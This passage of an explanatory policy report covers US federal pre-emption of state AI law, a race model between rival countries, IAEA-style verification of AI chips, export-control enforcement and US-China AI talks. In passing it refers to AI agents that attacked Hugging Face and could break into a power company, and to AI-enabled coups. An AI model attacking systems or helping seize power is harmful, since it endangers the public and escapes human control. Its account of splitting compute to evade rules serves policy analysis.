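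The hardest dispute is over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal law can act as a floor that states may raise, like the minimum wage, or as a ceiling that stops states from setting their own rules, like federal fuel economy standards. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would be a ceiling for transparency, audits and incident reports. Companies prefer a ceiling because they would follow one set of rules instead of up to fifty. Supporters of a floor reply that California acted while Congress did not, and that a weak ceiling would cancel the only American frontier AI rules in force. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

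On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the Act itself, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, says he would reject a bill that overrides stronger state laws. Trahan's version would probably win more Democratic votes, but it drops the override of stronger state laws, which was the main thing companies and many Republicans wanted from the bill. Democrats cannot pass it without some of those Republicans.

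A shock could change all of this. Wiblin expects it would take another incident at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack to produce a majority large enough to override a veto, and he wants people to draft good laws before then. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks, and many members voted for it without time to read it properly. One of its most disputed uses, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, continued until 2015.

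## Can rules hold across borders?

Any AI law that Congress passes will bind companies that operate or sell in the United States. A Chinese company that trains a model in China for Chinese customers can ignore it. Opponents of strict rules therefore argue that if a country holds back its own developers, a rival will simply overtake it. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The same day his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America must stay ahead.

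The race argument applies mostly to a ban or a pause of several years, because a rival could keep training after one country stopped. An audit or an incident report takes a large developer hardly any time, and a 30-day review like the one in Gottheimer's bill would delay a release without stopping work on the next model. China has also required companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, mainly so that officials can control what it says about politics.

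### When each country would race

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a country gains 40 points if it alone has superintelligence, loses 40 if only the other country has it, and gains no advantage if both do. Building it also risks a disaster that would hurt both countries, and the risk is higher if both are racing and skimping on safety. The table gives one country's results, and the other's are the mirror image. In the first column, the country puts the expected loss from disaster at 10 points if one side builds and 20 if both do. In the second, it puts the loss at 60 and 80.

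| What happens | Country that fears disaster a little | Country that fears disaster a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival stops | 30 | −20 |
| It stops, the rival races | −50 | −100 |
| Both race | −20 | −80 |

A country that fears disaster only a little does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, racing gives it a payoff of 30 instead of 0, and if the rival races, −20 instead of −50. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each ends up with −20, although each would have had 0 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

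A country that greatly fears disaster would still race if its rival were racing, but would prefer to stop if the rival had stopped. Its choice therefore depends on whether it believes the rival has stopped. With these figures, it should stop if it thinks the chance of that is more than 50 per cent. If it rated the harm from disaster a little lower, at 45 and 65, the chance would need to be more than 80 per cent.

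Good inspections could help in the first column too. Suppose that when a country is caught cheating, its rival starts racing again at once, and the cheater gets −20 instead of 30. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 60 per cent. An agreement could hold even between two governments that do not trust each other, as long as each could spot the other's cheating early enough.

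The model has only two countries, and both see the danger in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 40 points because they expect nobody to survive to benefit from them. A government that agreed with them would stop even if its rival did not. The American officials quoted above sound much closer to the first column.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites since the 1960s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and to let the agency verify this.

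A government declares its nuclear sites and how much material each one holds, and the operators then keep accounts. If a store begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30, it should hold 510. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit, weigh and sample the material, and compare the result with the accounts. Between visits they leave cameras running and seals on the containers. If they measure 509 kilograms, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error. If they measure 501, the shortfall is serious, because the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

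This system can detect material missing from a declared site, but it is much worse at finding undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and the agency learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger, voluntary agreement that requires broader declarations and allows short-notice visits and swabs for traces of nuclear material.

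Inspectors also cannot stop a government that no longer cares about being caught. In 1992 they found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, China or the three other nuclear powers it recognises to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their weapons. But an AI agreement would have to begin with the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, so the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles is a better precedent in that respect. For years afterwards, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

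### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because a large training run needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed in America, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. An inspector could record each chip as it leaves the factory. If the chips in declared data centres, in transit, in storage and scrapped added up to far fewer than the number made, that would suggest a hidden data centre.

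Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 500 kilometres. A cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one in Singapore. The cities are about 2,600 kilometres apart, and the round trip from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds.

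A very large data centre is hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a month, but it would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. McGinnis's claim that such work can be done in a garage does not hold for training on this scale.

The hardest part is finding out what the chips are doing. A data centre could be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next, and would look much the same from outside. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then rerun small pieces of the declared training to see whether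 the fingerprints matched. They would not need to check many chips. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

| What inspectors need | Nuclear version | AI version | Does the AI version exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration | Sites and material | Data centres and large training runs | Partly. Companies must notify the European Commission of models above its compute threshold |
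| Accounts | Weighing and stock records | Counting chips from factory to scrapyard | Only as company sales records and export licences |
| Location | Cameras and seals | Timed replies from chips | The software exists, but no treaty uses it |
| Site visits | Routine and short-notice inspections | Visits to data centres | American officials make some to enforce export rules |
| A check on use | Samples and swabs | Fingerprints of training runs | Only as research designs |

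Even the existing methods depend on trusting the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, to explain whether the H20 chip it sold there had a hidden tracking or shutdown function. Nvidia denied it. China would hardly accept inspections that rely on American hardware, and America would not trust Chinese hardware either. The two countries would probably have to design the inspection hardware together or attach a separate monitor that both could take apart.

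### What the chip controls have shown

Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China. It has had to find out where chips go without China's help, so its record gives some idea of how hard verification would be.

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they soon found a gap in the law that appeared to let them rent the chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

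Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, citing Bloomberg, reports that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. If each chip cost about $40,000 including its share of the server, that would be around 115,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. American officials suspect that some of the chips or their computing power went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the matter.

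The government was slow to act on its suspicions. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, but Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, seventeen months later. By then, reports had made the case a scandal by linking Nvidia's chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported that Commerce agents had handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, though Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

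Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, thinks even the blacklisting of Megaspeed has a gap. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reported that Commerce did not apply its rule on foreign-made products to the company, so chips made abroad could still reach it unless another American rule covered them. The gap matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The new licensing rule for Singapore, described below, may close much of it.

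The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The charges show that some smuggling happens, but not how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. A proper chip register would greatly narrow that range.

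The United States also loosened its own limits. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese buyers purchase Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that over the next six months the Commerce Department licensed 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could complete nearly nine training runs of 10^26 operations in a month. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reported that Tencent, which could have bought 150,000 of the chips, was already on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

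### The November rule on rented chips

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip exports. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 H100 chips. With that much computing, a run of 10^25 operations would take a little over 13 months.

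The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that starts renting its chips to Chinese companies after buying them can also come under the rule. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat the centre's refusal to provide those records as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

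Within days, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, and Samsung and TSMC held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. So the controls do affect large, visible companies, which have a lot to lose.

A company willing to cheat could split its computing among data centres, because the rule adds up computing across them only if they are linked. It could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, perhaps through shell companies, and stay below the limit at every one. Training a single model across them would be slow and awkward, but running ten copies of a finished model would be easy. Better training methods also weaken the rule. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, 750 chips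 will do in 2027 what 2,250 do now.

Other governments and companies are starting to collect some of the information that inspectors would want. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress is considering adding chip controls to the annual defence bill.

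### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It put the lag of open-weight models, from any country, at about three months in late 2025. The controls have not stopped Chinese developers. They may have slowed them, but nobody can measure how well those developers would have done with unlimited chips.

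The lag limits how much one country can achieve alone. With a seven-month lead, the United States could pause training for a few months to work on safety without falling behind, but not for ten years. A pause by the leader might also slow its followers a little, since they copy its published methods and sometimes train their models on its models' answers, but they would still have their own researchers and chips.

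Open-weight models also cross borders. An American licensing agency could punish American firms that sold access to a strong Chinese model, but it could not stop people from downloading the model. American licensing would therefore lose much of its effect within months unless China agreed to limit its open releases.

Chip controls may also make an agreement harder to verify. Counting chips is feasible now because almost all the best ones come from a few factories outside China. If the controls push China into making its own, outsiders won't know how many it has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own chip industry, and that they were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

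### Who would be in charge

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, proposed an international agency similar to the IAEA. It would oversee projects above some level of ability or computing power, and could inspect them, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and limit how they were released. Individual countries would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. The main objection is that the United States and China would have to let foreign inspectors into laboratories that both regard as military assets. If the agency found a violation, it could only report it, and governments would then have to agree on a response, which they struggled to do over North Korea.

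A joint laboratory would go further. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that one international institution should do all the work on the most advanced AI, while its member countries banned such work everywhere else. With no competitors, there would be no race. Governments have shared expensive physics research at CERN for decades, but CERN publishes its results, and they do not give any member an advantage in war. The people running a joint AI laboratory would control something every government wanted. If a faction or a dominant member took over the laboratory, nobody else would have a system strong enough to resist.

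Other people want a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A government could guard secrets better than a start-up can and could order its own project to stop. But an openly declared race would give China a strong reason to speed up, and success would put the most powerful technology in the world under one president's control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to seize power, and that those people can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs might remove that protection.

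Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since taken charge of Meta's AI work. They expect that if a country were about to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage it, first by hacking the training run and, if that failed, by attacking the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence, because each side would hold back knowing the other would act. The proposal's main attraction is that it needs no treaty.

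But deterrence works only if rivals can see the danger in time, and a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a training run that is going unusually well. If AI research sped up inside one company over a few months, foreign spies might notice too late. A government might also mistakenly bomb an ordinary data centre, which could start a war between nuclear powers. Clear limits that both sides could check would make such a mistake less likely.

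MIRI published the strictest plan, a draft treaty, in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Members would have to place any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need more than five years to reach the banned level, but only about three weeks to reach the monitored one. The treaty would also restrict research into building powerful AI with less computation, which would otherwise undermine the limit. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, force against a country that refused to comply.

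The draft is more complete than the other plans because it deals with hidden data centres and advances in methods, but it is also the most intrusive. Inspectors can count chips, but to police research they would need to know what scientists are thinking about and writing to one another. Whoever ran the coalition would have enormous power over computing everywhere, and countries outside it would have no reason to trust the members with that power. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it expects extinction otherwise, but someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent probably would not accept them.

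All of these plans, including deterrence, would work better if governments knew where the advanced chips were. Governments could therefore start a register of these chips now, without first agreeing on what it is for.

### The talks in December 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI, and neither can inspect anyone or make binding rules.

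The United States and China have gone slightly further with each other. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical. In early November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

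The channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree on anything else. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American military operation. A quick call could correct that if the American government knew about the accident. In July, it would not have known about the Hugging Face attack for more than a week, because OpenAI did not know either.

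Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. China's account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that they should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new promise. Monitoring would be very difficult, because satellites can detect a data centre but can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

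Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but they announced no training limits, inspections or shared safety standard. Meanwhile, the dispute over chips is getting worse. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump expects to see Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
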